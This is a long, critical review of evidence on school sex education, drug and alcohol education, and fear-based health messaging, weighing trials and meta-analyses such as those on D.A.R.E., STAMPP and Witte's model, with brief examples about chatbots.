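Studies of virginity pledges, in which teenagers promise to abstain until marriage, found similar results. Bearman and Brückner (2001), in *Promising the Future*, found that American teenagers who pledged started having sex much later than those who did not. The delay depended on how many others at the school had pledged, and disappeared where pledging was very common. Pledgers who broke the promise were less likely to use contraception the first time they had sex. But teenagers who choose to pledge tend to be more religious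 and more cautious about sex already. Rosenbaum (2009), in *Patient Teenagers?*, accounted for these differences by matching 289 pledgers to 645 non-pledgers who had held similar beliefs and attitudes before anyone pledged. Five years later, both groups were equally likely to have had sex before marriage and to test positive for an STI. Pledgers were less likely to have used condoms or other birth control in the past year, and 82% denied ever having pledged.

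The result on contraception is more worrying than anything in the Title V trial, but it is less certain because matching removes only the differences that researchers measure.

### What comprehensive programmes changed

The Community Guide's *HIV, Other STIs, and Teen Pregnancy*, from an American public-health task force, combines 62 studies of comprehensive programmes from 1988 to 2007. Some studies tested several programmes, each counted in the table as a separate "study arm".

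| Outcome | Approximate change | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Study arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having sex at all | down 12% | not given | 54 |
| How often | not given | 0.81 (0.72 to 0.90) | 14 |
| Number of partners | down 14% | 0.83 (0.74 to 0.93) | 27 |
| Unprotected sex | down 25% | 0.70 (0.60 to 0.82) | 28 |
| Using condoms, the pill or both | up 13% | 1.39 (1.19 to 1.62) | 50 |
| Using condoms | up 12% | 1.45 (1.20 to 1.74) | 44 |
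| Using condoms every time | not given | 1.24 (0.96 to 1.62) | 19 |
| Using the pill | up 22% | 1.29 (0.89 to 1.85) | 10 |
| Using condoms and the pill together | up 17% | 1.21 (0.70 to 2.12) | 4 |
| STIs | down 31% | 0.65 (0.47 to 0.90) | 8 |
| Pregnancy | down 11% | 0.88 (0.60 to 1.30) | 11 |

Pupils who took comprehensive courses had somewhat less sex on average (first row). This result matters most for the argument about mixed messages, because opponents of these courses say that teaching teenagers about condoms encourages them to have sex.

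The evidence on pregnancy is much weaker. *The effectiveness of group-based comprehensive risk-reduction and abstinence education interventions* (2012), the journal article on the review, concludes that comprehensive programmes are an effective way to reduce pregnancy, but the odds could have fallen by 40% or risen by 30% (interval 0.60 to 1.30). The fall in STIs is statistically significant, but it comes from only eight study arms. Most programmes that measured STIs were in community settings with teenagers at high risk, so a school can't learn much from this result about what its own health class would achieve.

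The same reviewers found 23 studies of abstinence education. The results varied so much with study design and length of follow-up that the reviewers drew no conclusion about whether it works. Their review therefore doesn't show that abstinence education fails, although people sometimes cite it as proof. KFF still describes the evidence for the newer "sexual risk avoidance" programmes as limited.

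Weed and Ericksen (2019), in *Re-Examining the Evidence for Comprehensive Sex Education in Schools*, dispute the favourable verdict on comprehensive programmes. They reviewed 103 studies of such programmes in schools and counted a programme as effective only if it improved protective outcomes, such as abstinence, consistent condom use or fewer pregnancies, across the whole group of pupils for at least a year. Few programmes met these criteria.

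Weed has spent much of his career evaluating abstinence programmes, and he and Ericksen judged those programmes more favourably from far fewer studies. Their criteria are still reasonable. In the Community Guide's own figures, the effect on condom use is statistically significant, but the effect on using condoms every time is not. Researchers who test many outcomes in many subgroups will usually find some improvement. However, the four Title V programmes would also fail these criteria.

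### Both kinds of course in one trial

Averages from separate reviews are a poor way to compare the two approaches, because the pupils, teachers and questionnaires differ. Two American trials tested both approaches, and their results differed.

John Jemmott and colleagues recruited 662 African American pupils in 6th and 7th grade from four schools in low-income areas. They randomly assigned the pupils to five weekend courses, described in *Teaching Teens About Abstinence May Delay Sexual Activity, Reduce Risk Behaviors* from NIMH, the American mental health institute that funded the trial. The courses were abstinence only, safer sex only, a short and a long comprehensive course, and general health as a control. The long comprehensive course lasted 12 hours and the others lasted 8.

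What Works Clearinghouse's *WWC Quick Review of the Report "Efficacy of a Theory-Based Abstinence-Only Intervention"* (2010) reports that, among pupils who had not had sex before the trial, 34% of the abstinence group had done so two years later, compared with 49% of the control group. None of the other courses had a significant effect on first sex. Both comprehensive courses reduced the share of pupils with several recent partners, from 14% to about 9%. No course changed consistent condom use.

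This is the best result abstinence education has had in a good trial, but the course would not have qualified for Title V money. Jemmott's teachers encouraged pupils to wait until they were better prepared for the consequences of sex, not necessarily until marriage, and did not present sex as bad. They had instructions not to discredit condoms and to correct pupils who underrated them. Pupils also practised resisting pressure, so the course combined an avoidance message with skill building, though all the skills were for avoiding sex.

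Jemmott told The Pennsylvania Gazette, in *Taking the Morality Out of Abstinence Sex-Ed*, that departing from the federal rules was critical to the course's success. This is plausible, but his trial did not test it. The course also differed from the Title V programmes in its length, teachers and pupils, and he followed pupils for two years rather than the four to six in the Title V surveys. If the course delayed first sex by only a year or two, the effect could appear in his results but not in a Title V survey.

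The trial's 12-hour comprehensive course had four hours on abstinence, four on safer sex and four of general content that suited both, according to Blueprints for Healthy Youth Development's *Promoting Health Among Teens! (Comprehensive)*, an entry in a registry of tested programmes. Its pupils apparently got about as much teaching on abstinence as the abstinence group, plus lessons on safer sex, yet they did not clearly delay sex, which is awkward for supporters of comprehensive courses. Perhaps the extra lessons diluted the abstinence message. But the researchers compared each course only with the control group, so the trial does not show that the abstinence course beat the comprehensive one.

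Each group also had only about 100 pupils who had not yet had sex, so the true effect of the abstinence course could be anything from a couple of percentage points to nearly 30. What Works Clearinghouse rates the trial as well run but warns that the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the greater risk of a chance finding. The pupils were volunteers, and at least 95% attended the abstinence sessions, according to Blueprints for Healthy Youth Development's *Promoting Health Among Teens! (Abstinence Only)*. Attendance may be lower in an ordinary school.

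Jemmott later tried an abstinence course for parents and children together, in a religious and a non-religious version. *Effect of Parent‐Based Sexual Health Education on Parent–Adolescent Communication*, a 2025 review, reports that over 18 months one version reduced the number of recent partners (risk ratio 0.57) and the other did not (0.92). A risk ratio is the risk in the taught group divided by the risk in the control group. Neither version changed consistent condom use.

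The second trial that included both approaches comes closer to isolating the effect of the federal rules' content. Markham, Tortolero and colleagues, in *Sexual Risk Avoidance and Sexual Risk Reduction Interventions For Middle School Youth* (2012), adapted an existing comprehensive course into an abstinence-until-marriage version that met the federal definition. Each course had 24 lessons over two years, and 17 lessons were nearly identical in both. In the rest, the abstinence course dealt with marriage and character, while the comprehensive course recommended waiting until older to have sex and used a computer activity to have pupils practise the steps for using a condom. They assigned five schools to each course and five to ordinary health classes, and analysed results from 1,258 pupils, from 7th grade into 9th.

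| Compared with ordinary health classes | Abstinence until marriage | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Started having any kind of sex | no significant difference | odds ratio 0.65 (0.54 to 0.77) |
| Unprotected sex the last time | 0.70 (0.52 to 0.93) | 0.67 (0.47 to 0.96) |
| Two or more recent partners | 1.69 (1.01 to 2.82) | no significant effect reported |

In this study, the comprehensive course delayed sex, but the federally approved abstinence course did so only among Hispanic pupils. Pupils in the abstinence course were more likely to have had several recent sexual partners, although the confidence interval barely excludes no effect. They were no more likely to have had unprotected sex, but this measure counted pupils who had never had sex as protected.

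With only five schools per group, one unusual school can distort the results. Markham and colleagues checked for this by leaving out one school at a time. The odds ratio for first sex stayed between 0.61 and 0.68 for the comprehensive course but ranged from 0.67 to 1.27 for the abstinence course, which could therefore look helpful or harmful depending on which school they dropped. Control pupils were also more sexually experienced at the start, so the researchers had to adjust for this difference.

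The two trials had conflicting results on which approach delays first sex, and neither is large enough to settle the question. Neither trial found that teaching about condoms led more pupils to start having sex, or that abstinence teaching led to less use of protection. Both courses that delayed first sex taught pupils to wait, gave them accurate information about condoms and had them practise skills.

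### When researchers measured infections and pregnancies

Nearly all of these results come from what teenagers reported about themselves. *School‐based interventions for preventing HIV, sexually transmitted infections, and pregnancy in adolescents* (2016), a review from the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, included only randomised trials that also measured infections or pregnancies objectively. Eight trials qualified, with 55,157 participants in total. Five were in sub-Saharan Africa, and the others were in Chile, England and Scotland.

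| Effect of lessons alone | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | 1.03 (0.80 to 1.32) | 3 |
| Genital herpes virus | 1.04 (0.94 to 1.15) | 3 |
| Syphilis | 0.81 (0.47 to 1.39) | 1 |
| Pregnant at the end of the trial | 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16) | 3 |

The reviewers found little evidence that lessons alone prevent infections or pregnancies. This finding covers both approaches, since the Kenyan course taught abstinence until marriage and the British courses taught contraception.

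Pregnancies appeared to fall over longer periods (risk ratio 0.55), but this result depended on the Chilean trial of an abstinence-focused course, which reported about 80% fewer pregnancies. The reviewers distrusted that trial because its researchers had relied on school records in a country where abortion was illegal, so families had good reason to hide a pregnancy. Without the trial, the ratio was 0.93, with an interval of 0.81 to 1.08.

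Two of the eight trials tested incentives to stay in school, either monthly cash for girls or free uniforms for pupils, instead of lessons about sex. Pregnancies fell by about a quarter, although the confidence interval (0.58 to 0.99) only just excludes no effect. Keeping girls in school may do more than teaching them about sex there, but two trials are limited evidence.

### Why questionnaires and medical tests disagree

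One possible reason is that lessons make some pupils less honest in surveys. Suppose that 30% of pupils in both groups have unprotected sex, but a fifth of those in the taught group hide it. The survey would show 24% against 30%, an odds ratio of 0.74, although the lesson changed nobody's behaviour. The Community Guide's estimate for unprotected sex is 0.70, so moderate dishonesty could account for most of it. This example is hypothetical, and some researchers worked hard to guard against dishonest answers. Jemmott's team, for example, measured each pupil's tendency to give socially approved answers and found no link with the results.

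False answers can't be the whole explanation, because the questionnaires in the Cochrane trials showed almost no effect either. The risk ratio was 0.96 for starting to have sex and 1.00 for using a condom at last intercourse. If pupils routinely gave the answers they thought researchers wanted, the lessons should have looked effective in these trials too.

Much of the disagreement is therefore between different sets of studies. *School Based Sex Education and HIV Prevention in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Fonner, Armstrong and colleagues, 2014) found much better results than the Cochrane review in similar places, with odds ratios of 0.66 for starting to have sex and 1.34 for condom use. But only 25 of its 64 studies were randomised, and some only compared pupils before and after a course. Weaker study designs probably explain some of the difference, though the courses differed as well.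 The effect on knowledge (*g* = 0.63) was also more than twice as large as the effect on pupils' confidence that they could refuse sex or use a condom (*g* = 0.25).

Even a real change in behaviour may prevent few pregnancies or infections. A teenager who starts using condoms half the time will show improvement in many surveys, but can still become pregnant the other half of the time. Teenagers can also catch an infection only from a partner who has it. A 25% fall in unprotected sex therefore need not produce a 25% fall in pregnancies or infections.

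Rare outcomes are also hard to study. The Cochrane reviewers calculated that a trial would need 43,576 participants to detect a 25% fall in HIV where 1% of adolescents have it. They had 14,163, so they could easily have missed a worthwhile effect. For pregnancy, a trial would need only 4,494 participants and they had 8,280, so a small sample does not explain why pregnancies failed to fall.

Most trials of school programmes meant to improve contraceptive use have not measured unintended pregnancies. *Interventions to prevent unintended pregnancies among adolescents*, a 2023 overview, examined an earlier review of 21 such trials and found that only five had done so.

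### Births in whole states and counties

Official birth records avoid false answers and cover far more people than any trial. In *Abstinence-Only Education and Teen Pregnancy Rates*, Stanger-Hall and Hall (2011) compared 48 American states. States whose laws or policies stressed abstinence until marriage averaged 73 pregnancies per 1,000 teenage girls, and those that covered abstinence within comprehensive teaching averaged 56. The pattern remained after they adjusted for income, education and ethnicity. Their conclusion that abstinence policies probably cause pregnancies goes well beyond their evidence, because states with many teenage pregnancies may have adopted strict abstinence policies in response, and more religious states may differ in many other ways.

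Mark and Wu used a stronger method. From 2010, the federal government funded more comprehensive programmes through local organisations in certain counties. Mark and Wu compared the change in teenage birth rates in 55 funded counties with the change over the same years in unfunded counties in the same state. If births fell by 10% in funded counties and 7% in the others, for example, they would attribute roughly 3 percentage points of the fall to the programme. This method works only if both sets of counties would have followed the same trend without the funding, and their trends did match before it began.

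Mark and Wu's preferred estimate is that funding reduced teenage births by 3.3%, with an interval of 0.3% to 6.3%. This is the best evidence that comprehensive programmes prevent births and don't just change what teenagers report. But the interval only just excludes zero, and they didn't know how many teenagers in each county took part. If one in ten did, births among participants would have had to fall by about a third to produce a 3.3% fall across the county, unless the lessons also influenced their friends. That would be a surprisingly large effect for courses of this kind. The programmes may have concentrated on the teenagers most likely to become parents, or something else may have reduced births in the same counties.

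Trials of programmes funded by the same federal scheme were less encouraging. Mark and Wu cite a review of 19 attempts to repeat programmes that had succeeded before. About 20% worked again, 42% did not, and the remaining trials had problems that made them inconclusive. Among 22 new programmes, 36% moderately reduced pregnancy or unprotected sex, and another 36% had no effect. One programme that had worked in an earlier trial had no effect when organisers expanded it. A comprehensive course that did well in one trial may therefore not work as well when a school adopts it.

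## What drug and alcohol education did to behaviour

Drug educators face much the same choice as sex educators, but they have tried more kinds of lesson. There are four main kinds, and most courses mix them:

- *Information.* Teachers describe drugs and their dangers, on the theory that pupils who know the facts will stay away.
- *Resistance.* Pupils learn to notice pressure from friends and advertising, and practise refusing. This is the "just say no" approach. Many of these courses also correct pupils' beliefs about how many people their age use drugs, since pupils tend to guess too high.
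- *Social and life skills.* Pupils practise general skills, such as making decisions, coping with stress and speaking up for themselves, which should also help them when somebody offers them drugs.
- *Harm reduction.* Pupils learn how to avoid getting hurt, for example by judging how much alcohol is in a glass or recognising an overdose.

There is little evidence that courses that only give pupils information reduce drug use. *Universal school-based prevention for illicit drug use* (Faggiano, Minozzi and colleagues, 2014), a Cochrane review of 51 randomised trials, found only one trial that measured this, and it showed no effect, although pupils who took such courses knew more about drugs. One trial is weak evidence, but few course designers now rely on information alone, and most of the research concerns the other approaches.

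### D.A.R.E.

Drug Abuse Resistance Education, or D.A.R.E., is the best-known example of the resistance approach. *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review* (Pan and Bai, 2009) describes how a Los Angeles school district and the city's police started it in 1983. A police officer taught 17 classroom lessons of 45 to 60 minutes, usually once a week. Officers told children about tobacco, alcohol and illegal drugs and taught them to resist pressure from friends. The lessons included some role play and a lot of lecturing. The course cost at least $100 per pupil, and by 2007 about 26 million American children had taken it.

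*How effective is drug abuse resistance education?* (Ennett, Tobler and colleagues, 1994) combined eight rigorous evaluations of D.A.R.E. The average effect size for drug use was 0.06, and no evaluation found more than 0.11. An effect of 0.06 means that the average D.A.R.E. pupil did better than about 52% of the control group, compared with 50% if the course had no effect. Even this estimate may be too high, because Pan and Bai note that four of the eight evaluations were annual reports written for D.A.R.E. agencies.

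Ten years later, West and O'Neal (2004), in *Project D.A.R.E. outcome effectiveness revisited*, found an average effect of 0.023, with an interval of −0.04 to 0.08. The top of that interval is less than half of what researchers usually call a small effect, so West and O'Neal could be fairly sure that D.A.R.E. had little effect. Barry, a doctor who appraised their work for American family physicians, agreed that D.A.R.E. is ineffective, but complained that they had not described any search for unpublished studies or assessed the quality of the published ones. Unpublished studies more often have disappointing results, so a wider search would probably not have made D.A.R.E. look more effective.

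Pan and Bai combined 20 studies and found an average effect of 0.05 on drug use. The study with the largest effect (0.36) had only 28 pupils in its control group, and the one with the longest follow-up, ten years, found −0.05. They also found an average effect of 0.10 on what they call psychosocial behaviour, which covers self-esteem, resistance to peer pressure, and attitudes to drugs and the police. That effect was real but seems to have faded. The four studies that questioned pupils straight after the course found effects of 0.12 to 0.38, while the six that waited two years or more found −0.09 to 0.11.

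### Why D.A.R.E. stayed popular

Schools kept D.A.R.E. for many years after the first bad results. Parents thought the officers were good teachers, and classroom teachers rated the role play and graduation ceremony highly. Neither had a control group for comparison. Most 11-year-olds do not take drugs whether or not a police officer has visited, so the course must have appeared to work nearly everywhere.

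According to Youth Today's *A Dareing Rescue* (2001), D.A.R.E. at first welcomed the research behind the 1994 meta-analysis, which the US justice department's research institute had commissioned, and expected the results to supply "ammunition" against people who doubted that the course worked. When the researchers presented preliminary results in 1993, D.A.R.E. publicly attacked the study and lobbied the institute to suppress it. The institute declined to endorse the report, but said it was following its peer reviewers, not giving in to pressure. A public health journal published the findings anyway.

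D.A.R.E.'s organisation was also useful to schools and police forces. *Substance abuse prevention infrastructure*, a survey of how D.A.R.E. works, describes a network that recruits and trains officers, checks their teaching and helps to raise money, and it treats this network as separate from what the officers teach. Few rival courses had anything similar. *Public Health Implications of Cannabis Legalization* reports that D.A.R.E. likewise came to see itself as a means of delivering a course and looked for a better one.

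### Keepin' it REAL

D.A.R.E. tried one replacement course in the 2000s without success, according to *Fidelity of D.A.R.E. Officers’ Delivery of “keepin’ it REAL”*, and then adopted an existing course called keepin' it REAL. REAL stands for refuse, explain, avoid and leave, the four strategies that pupils practise. In 2014, Scientific American wrote in *The New D.A.R.E. Program* that "This One Works".

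However, the good results came from a different version, which ordinary teachers taught in middle school. It reduced drug use in several American studies, and *Social Validity in Spain of the Mantente REAL Prevention Program* says that adapted versions also worked in Mexico, Guatemala and Uruguay. D.A.R.E. officers teach both 5th- and 7th-graders, but Gusmoes, Garcia-Cerde and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation fidelity of a Brazilian drug use prevention program*, point out that a version for 5th-graders had failed and that the developers recommended teaching only the 7th-grade course.

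The best test of the officers' version comes from Brazil, where military police teach a translation of it. *Effectiveness of a school-based substance use prevention program taught by police officers* (Sanchez, Valente and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised trials with 4,030 pupils in 5th and 7th grade at 30 schools in São Paulo. The researchers had no part in delivering the course. Nine months after the first questionnaire, they found no evidence that it prevented drug use in either grade. Among 7th-graders who were already binge drinking, those who took the course were more likely to continue.

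Gusmoes and colleagues then checked whether bad teaching by the officers could explain the results. They counted a class as well taught if the officer delivered at least 80% of the activities as planned. In 7th grade, 29% of pupils in well-taught classes had drunk alcohol in the past six months, compared with 25% in the other classes and 26% in the control group. Teaching the course as planned made no significant difference to drug use. However, the officers rated their own lessons, and about a quarter of pupils were missing from the final survey. The course also seems to have been translated without being adapted for Brazil, so an American version could do better.

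American evidence on that point is poor. *D.A.R.E./keepin’ it REAL elementary curriculum* (Hansen, Beamon and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the 5th-grade course under a contract with D.A.R.E. America. The study used "virtual controls" instead of a real control group. An algorithm estimated how much each pupil would have drunk without the course, based on the pupil's age and attitudes and on data from 25 earlier studies. At the follow-up a year after the first survey, 1.8% of pupils had drunk alcohol in the past month, against an estimated 9.7% without the course.

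The algorithm's estimates of drinking look too high. Before the first lesson, it put drinking at 2.4%, when the real figure was 1.7%. It also relied on a correlation between attitudes and drinking that was much weaker among these pupils (−0.15) than in the earlier studies (−0.52). The pandemic kept many pupils at home, where they probably had fewer chances to drink with friends, and only 24% of the original 6,122 completed a usable follow-up survey. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the course is having a positive effect, but they can't show this without comparing the results with those of real pupils who did not take it.

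### Life skills courses

Life skills courses have a better record than D.A.R.E., but their effects are also small. Faggiano and colleagues compared each type of course with ordinary schooling. The table gives risk ratios for marijuana use.

| Type of course | Less than a year later | A year or more later |
|---|---|---|
| Life skills | 0.90 (0.81 to 1.01), 4 trials | 0.86 (0.74 to 1.00), 1 trial |
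| Resistance, with correction of beliefs about peers | 0.88 (0.72 to 1.07), 3 trials | 0.95 (0.81 to 1.13), 1 trial |
| Both together | 0.79 (0.59 to 1.05), 3 trials | 0.83 (0.69 to 0.99), 6 trials |

In the only long-term trial of a life skills course, 217 of every 1,000 pupils used marijuana after ordinary schooling, compared with 186 after the course. If the effect is real, a school would have to teach about 32 pupils to prevent one from using marijuana. The combined courses have the firmest result, based on 26,910 pupils, but the intervals overlap too much for the table to show which type of course is best.

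Some results are missing from these averages because the researchers did not report them in a form that Faggiano and colleagues could combine. Seven such trials measured the long-term effect of life skills courses on marijuana use. Two found a benefit, three found no clear difference, one found that the taught pupils did significantly worse, and one found a weaker tendency in the same direction. The true average for life skills courses is therefore probably closer to no effect than the average in the table. The most striking figure in the review, a 73% fall in the use of any drug, is also somewhat doubtful. It comes from two trials that followed pupils for less than a year and in which few pupils used drugs (31 in every 1,000 without the course and 8 with it), and a third trial found no difference.

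Faggiano and colleagues conclude that school courses have small effects and should be only one part of a wider effort to prevent drug use.

The American psychologist Gilbert Botvin developed LifeSkills Training, the best-known life skills course. *Preventing Alcohol and Tobacco Use Through Life Skills Training* describes his team's largest trial, with nearly 6,000 pupils from 56 schools in New York State. Specially trained teachers gave the course in 7th grade and short refresher sessions in 8th and 9th grade. At the end of 12th grade, about three years after the last refresher, significantly fewer of the taught pupils smoked than in the control group, and fewer got drunk at least once a month. But the two groups drank equally often.

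The results were better still among pupils whose teachers had followed the course closely. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because schools were assigned to the course at random, but how closely teachers followed it was not random. Conscientious teachers may work in calmer schools, where fewer pupils would have smoked anyway.

A more general objection is that people who develop a course often run the trials that make its reputation. They may profit from a good result, and they usually have some freedom to choose which outcomes to stress. They also tend to train and supervise teachers more carefully than a school district would, so even an honest trial can show what a course achieves in ideal conditions rather than what a typical buyer will get. For example, all five studies that Hansen and colleagues cite as evidence for keepin' it REAL have one of its two original creators as lead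 author.

LifeSkills Training has had at least some outside testing. *Examining subgroup effects by socioeconomic status of public health interventions* summarises a trial by Richard Spoth and colleagues, with 1,677 pupils at 36 schools in the American Midwest. Some schools taught LifeSkills Training alone, some added a seven-session course for families, and the rest were controls. By 12th grade, at least one of the two taught groups did better than the control group on every measure of starting to use alcohol, tobacco or marijuana. This is encouraging, but "at least one" could mean only the group with the family sessions, so the effect of LifeSkills Training alone is unclear.

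### Harm reduction courses

The School Health and Alcohol Harm Reduction Project (SHAHRP), which began in Australia, persuaded many researchers that schools could teach safer drinking. Its lessons covered the strength of drinks, the risks of a night out and ways to handle pressure. Midford, Cahill and colleagues (2012) report in *Drug education in victorian schools (DEVS)* that pupils who took the lessons experienced 22.9% less harm from alcohol than the control group. The harms on the questionnaire ranged from hangovers to fights.

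Pupils were not randomly assigned to SHAHRP, so the groups may have differed from the start in ways the researchers could not measure. Midford co-authored the SHAHRP results he cites, so the worry about developers testing their own courses applies to harm reduction too.

A much stronger trial followed in Northern Ireland and Scotland, and Percy and colleagues took their data on attitudes from it. In *Steps Towards Alcohol Misuse Prevention Programme (STAMPP)*, McKay, Agus and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 105 schools to an adapted version of SHAHRP or to their usual alcohol education. Pupils in the adapted programme had six lessons at age 12 or 13 and four more a year later. Their schools also invited parents to an evening about setting family rules on alcohol.

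| About a year after the programme ended | STAMPP | Usual lessons | Comparison (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drank heavily in the past 30 days | 17% | 26% | odds ratio 0.60 (0.49 to 0.73) |
| Any harm from own drinking in the past six months | 35% | 39% | not given |
| Number of such harms | not given | not given | rate ratio 0.92 (0.78 to 1.05) |

The fall in heavy drinking, equal to one fewer heavy drinker for every 12 pupils taught, is the most impressive result in this field. But the number of harms, which the harm reduction course was meant to reduce, did not clearly change.

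There are several possible explanations, and the trial does not establish which is right. McKay and colleagues point out that harms were uncommon at this age and think an effect could appear later. The pupils who cut down may have been those who only just counted as heavy drinkers, while the ones getting into fights carried on as before. The lessons taught pupils to count units of alcohol, so some may have answered the question about heavy drinking differently without drinking less, although the questionnaire had pictures to prevent this.

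There are other reasons for some caution. Pupils knew whether they had taken the course, as did some of the people collecting the questionnaires, so taught pupils may have played down their drinking. None of the secondary outcomes improved significantly by the final survey. About a fifth of pupils had no final answer on heavy drinking. The result held under most assumptions about these pupils, but not under the least favourable one, that all the missing pupils from the STAMPP schools drank heavily and none of those from the other schools did. That assumption is far-fetched, since the two groups lost pupils at nearly the same rate.

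Few parents came to the evenings (9% of those eligible in Northern Ireland and 2.5% in Scotland), so any changes were probably due mostly to the lessons. But McKay and colleagues also describe a Dutch programme in which lessons reduced pupils' drinking only when parents also took part.

In the Australian state of Victoria, Midford and colleagues designed a trial that extended the approach to tobacco, cannabis and other illegal drugs. The DEVS course has ten lessons for pupils aged 13 to 14 and eight more the following year. Pupils practise pouring standard drinks, refusing offers and asking adults for help. They also compare their guesses about other people's drug use with the real figures, and learn first aid for an overdose. Teachers get two days of training each year, and some of the homework involves a parent. The designers predicted that these pupils might be no less likely to drink,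 smoke or take drugs, but would do so less dangerously and come to less harm.

Midford and colleagues' paper is a plan for the trial and reports no outcomes, so it is not evidence that the lessons work. The plan has weaknesses too. Only 65% of pupils and parents agreed to take part, and they may have been the more cautious ones. There were 1,746 pupils, which sounds like plenty, but they came from just 21 schools, seven of them controls. The STAMPP researchers planned their trial with an intraclass correlation of 0.09. With about 83 pupils per school, that gives a design effect of:

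1 + (83 − 1) × 0.09 = 8.4

On this assumption, the 1,746 pupils would provide about as much information as 210 pupils assigned individually. The DEVS researchers calculated that they needed 364, and allowed for a design effect of only 1.48, taken from SHAHRP. A trial of this size could easily miss a small benefit.

Safety First is an American course from the Drug Policy Alliance, which campaigns for less punitive drug laws. Fischer (2022), in *School-based harm reduction with adolescents*, surveyed 701 pupils, mostly aged 14 or 15, before and after they took the course at six schools in New York and San Francisco. The share who could describe the signs of an opioid overdose rose from 1% to 42%. Pupils also reported using less marijuana, alcohol and prescription drugs by the end of the course.

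Knowledge about overdoses rose so much that the lessons almost certainly caused the increase, and that knowledge could save somebody's life. It is less clear that the lessons caused the fall in drug use, because the pilot had no control group. Pupils may have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted, or use may have fallen for reasons unrelated to the course. Fischer acknowledges the missing control group but still writes that the lessons influenced pupils' behaviour, which the study can't establish. The study also ended with the course, so it can't show whether any change lasted.

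In the pilot, some opinions also counted as knowledge. Pupils got the question on how to "advocate for a drug policy" right if they suggested measures such as counselling instead of suspension. Many people would agree with them, but a pupil who favours suspension just has a different opinion. The lessons may also have confused pupils on some factual points. After the course, they agreed more strongly that alcohol helps people deal with uncomfortable feelings, although the course's designers wanted them to disagree.

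### What the successful courses had in common

Reviewers and course designers often recommend the same few components. These recur in courses that changed behaviour, but researchers have rarely tested them separately.

Practice has the most support. EMCDDA, the EU's drugs agency, cites an average effect on drug use of 0.21 for interactive courses and −0.05 for lectures. Ennett and colleagues likewise found that D.A.R.E. did worse than interactive courses. Both findings compare separate trials, however, so the interactive courses may also have had better teachers or material. None of the trials described here isolated the effect of practice by giving some classes a lecture and others an exercise on the same content. Practice also doesn't guarantee success, since the course that failed in Brazil included many activities.

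A pupil who thinks that everybody else drinks may feel odd for not drinking, and in theory accurate figures can remove that pressure. Courses usually combine this correction with practice in refusing, so it is hard to say how much the correction adds. In Faggiano and colleagues' review, the combination had weak effects unless the course also taught life skills. The correction can only work where pupils overestimate how many of their peers drink, so a teacher needs to know the real figures for their own pupils.

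The evidence for booster sessions is mostly circumstantial. LifeSkills Training has them, and STAMPP added four lessons in its second year. Both had effects that lasted at least a year after the teaching stopped, whereas D.A.R.E.'s effects on attitudes faded. However, neither the LifeSkills trial nor the STAMPP trial included schools that taught only the first lessons. Spreading lessons over several years may help pupils remember them, or it may just mean that some lessons come when pupils are old enough to be offered a drink. The number of lessons seems to matter less, because STAMPP had only ten and D.A.R.E. had 17.

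Even a course with all the recommended components may not have the same effects in another country. Brazil's health ministry adapted Unplugged, a European drug prevention course, for Brazilian schools. Sanchez, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness evaluation of the school-based drug prevention program #Tamojunto2.0*, report that its effects in Brazil were contradictory and differed from those in Europe, and that the course had to be revised in 2018 to restore essential parts of the original.

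## Deciding whether to frighten people

Lessons about drugs often dwell on the damage drugs do, and public education about AI could take the same approach. Researchers call a message that stresses a threat in order to change behaviour a fear appeal. Health organisations disagree about whether to use fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, a prevention group, considers them ineffective.

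### How fear is supposed to lead to action

Most research on fear appeals starts from protection motivation theory, which the American psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975 and later revised. In his theory, people make two judgements when they receive a warning, such as a teacher telling a pupil that he will never learn to write if a chatbot writes his essays.

The pupil first judges the threat by considering how bad it would be to write poorly (severity) and how likely he is to do so (susceptibility). He then weighs these against what he would gain from using the chatbot, such as a free evening.

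He also judges whether writing his own first drafts would solve the problem (response efficacy) and whether he could manage to do it (self-efficacy). He weighs both against the effort involved. Rogers expected people to protect themselves when they take the threat seriously and also believe in the solution.

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, developed this into the extended parallel process model in 1992, mainly to explain why fear appeals sometimes fail. In her model, people judge the threat first and, if they see little, ignore the message without considering solutions. If they do see a threat, they become afraid and then consider whether the recommended action would help.

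| | Believes the action works and is manageable | Does not believe this |
|---|---|---|
| Sees a serious threat | Takes the action | Denies the threat or avoids the message |
| Sees little threat | Ignores the message | Ignores the message |

Witte called the top left outcome danger control, because the person deals with the danger. The top right outcome is fear control. The person can't see how to reduce the danger, so he reduces the fear instead, perhaps by deciding that the teacher is exaggerating. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach had listed such responses in 1953, long before Witte, including inattention, hostility to the speaker, and forgetting or playing down the message. Another such response is reactance, the urge to do something because one has been told not to.

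The model helps distinguish failures that look the same to a teacher. Stinton's students, who accept the risk of made-up answers, seem to be in the bottom row. A teenager who fears that she depends too much on a companion chatbot, but has nobody else to talk to, is in the top right, and frightening her further would probably not help.

### Why researchers disagree

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, carried out the largest meta-analysis of the subject, covering 127 articles and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with others who received a milder message, a neutral one or none. The average effect size was 0.29, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.35. This means that the average person in the frightened groups ended up closer to what the message recommended than about 61% of the comparison groups. Tannenbaum and colleagues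 also compared different kinds of message, action and audience:

| Comparison | Average effect size (95% interval) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Message included an efficacy statement | 0.43 (0.31 to 0.55) | 92 |
| Message had no efficacy statement | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.29) | 154 |
| Recommended something people do once | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) | 82 |
| Recommended something people must keep doing | 0.21 (0.14 to 0.29) | 166 |
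| Very frightening message against a moderately frightening one | −0.05 (−0.34 to 0.24) | 21 |

"Appealing to Fear", a 2015 meta-analysis, concluded that fear appeals work in nearly all conditions and identified none in which they backfire. Efficacy statements made the messages more effective, but fear appeals without them had a positive effect on average.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok had reached a much more cautious conclusion in *Threatening communication* (2013). They found that threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and that raising efficacy did so only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71). They advise against using threats unless pilot studies show that the programme increases people's efficacy.

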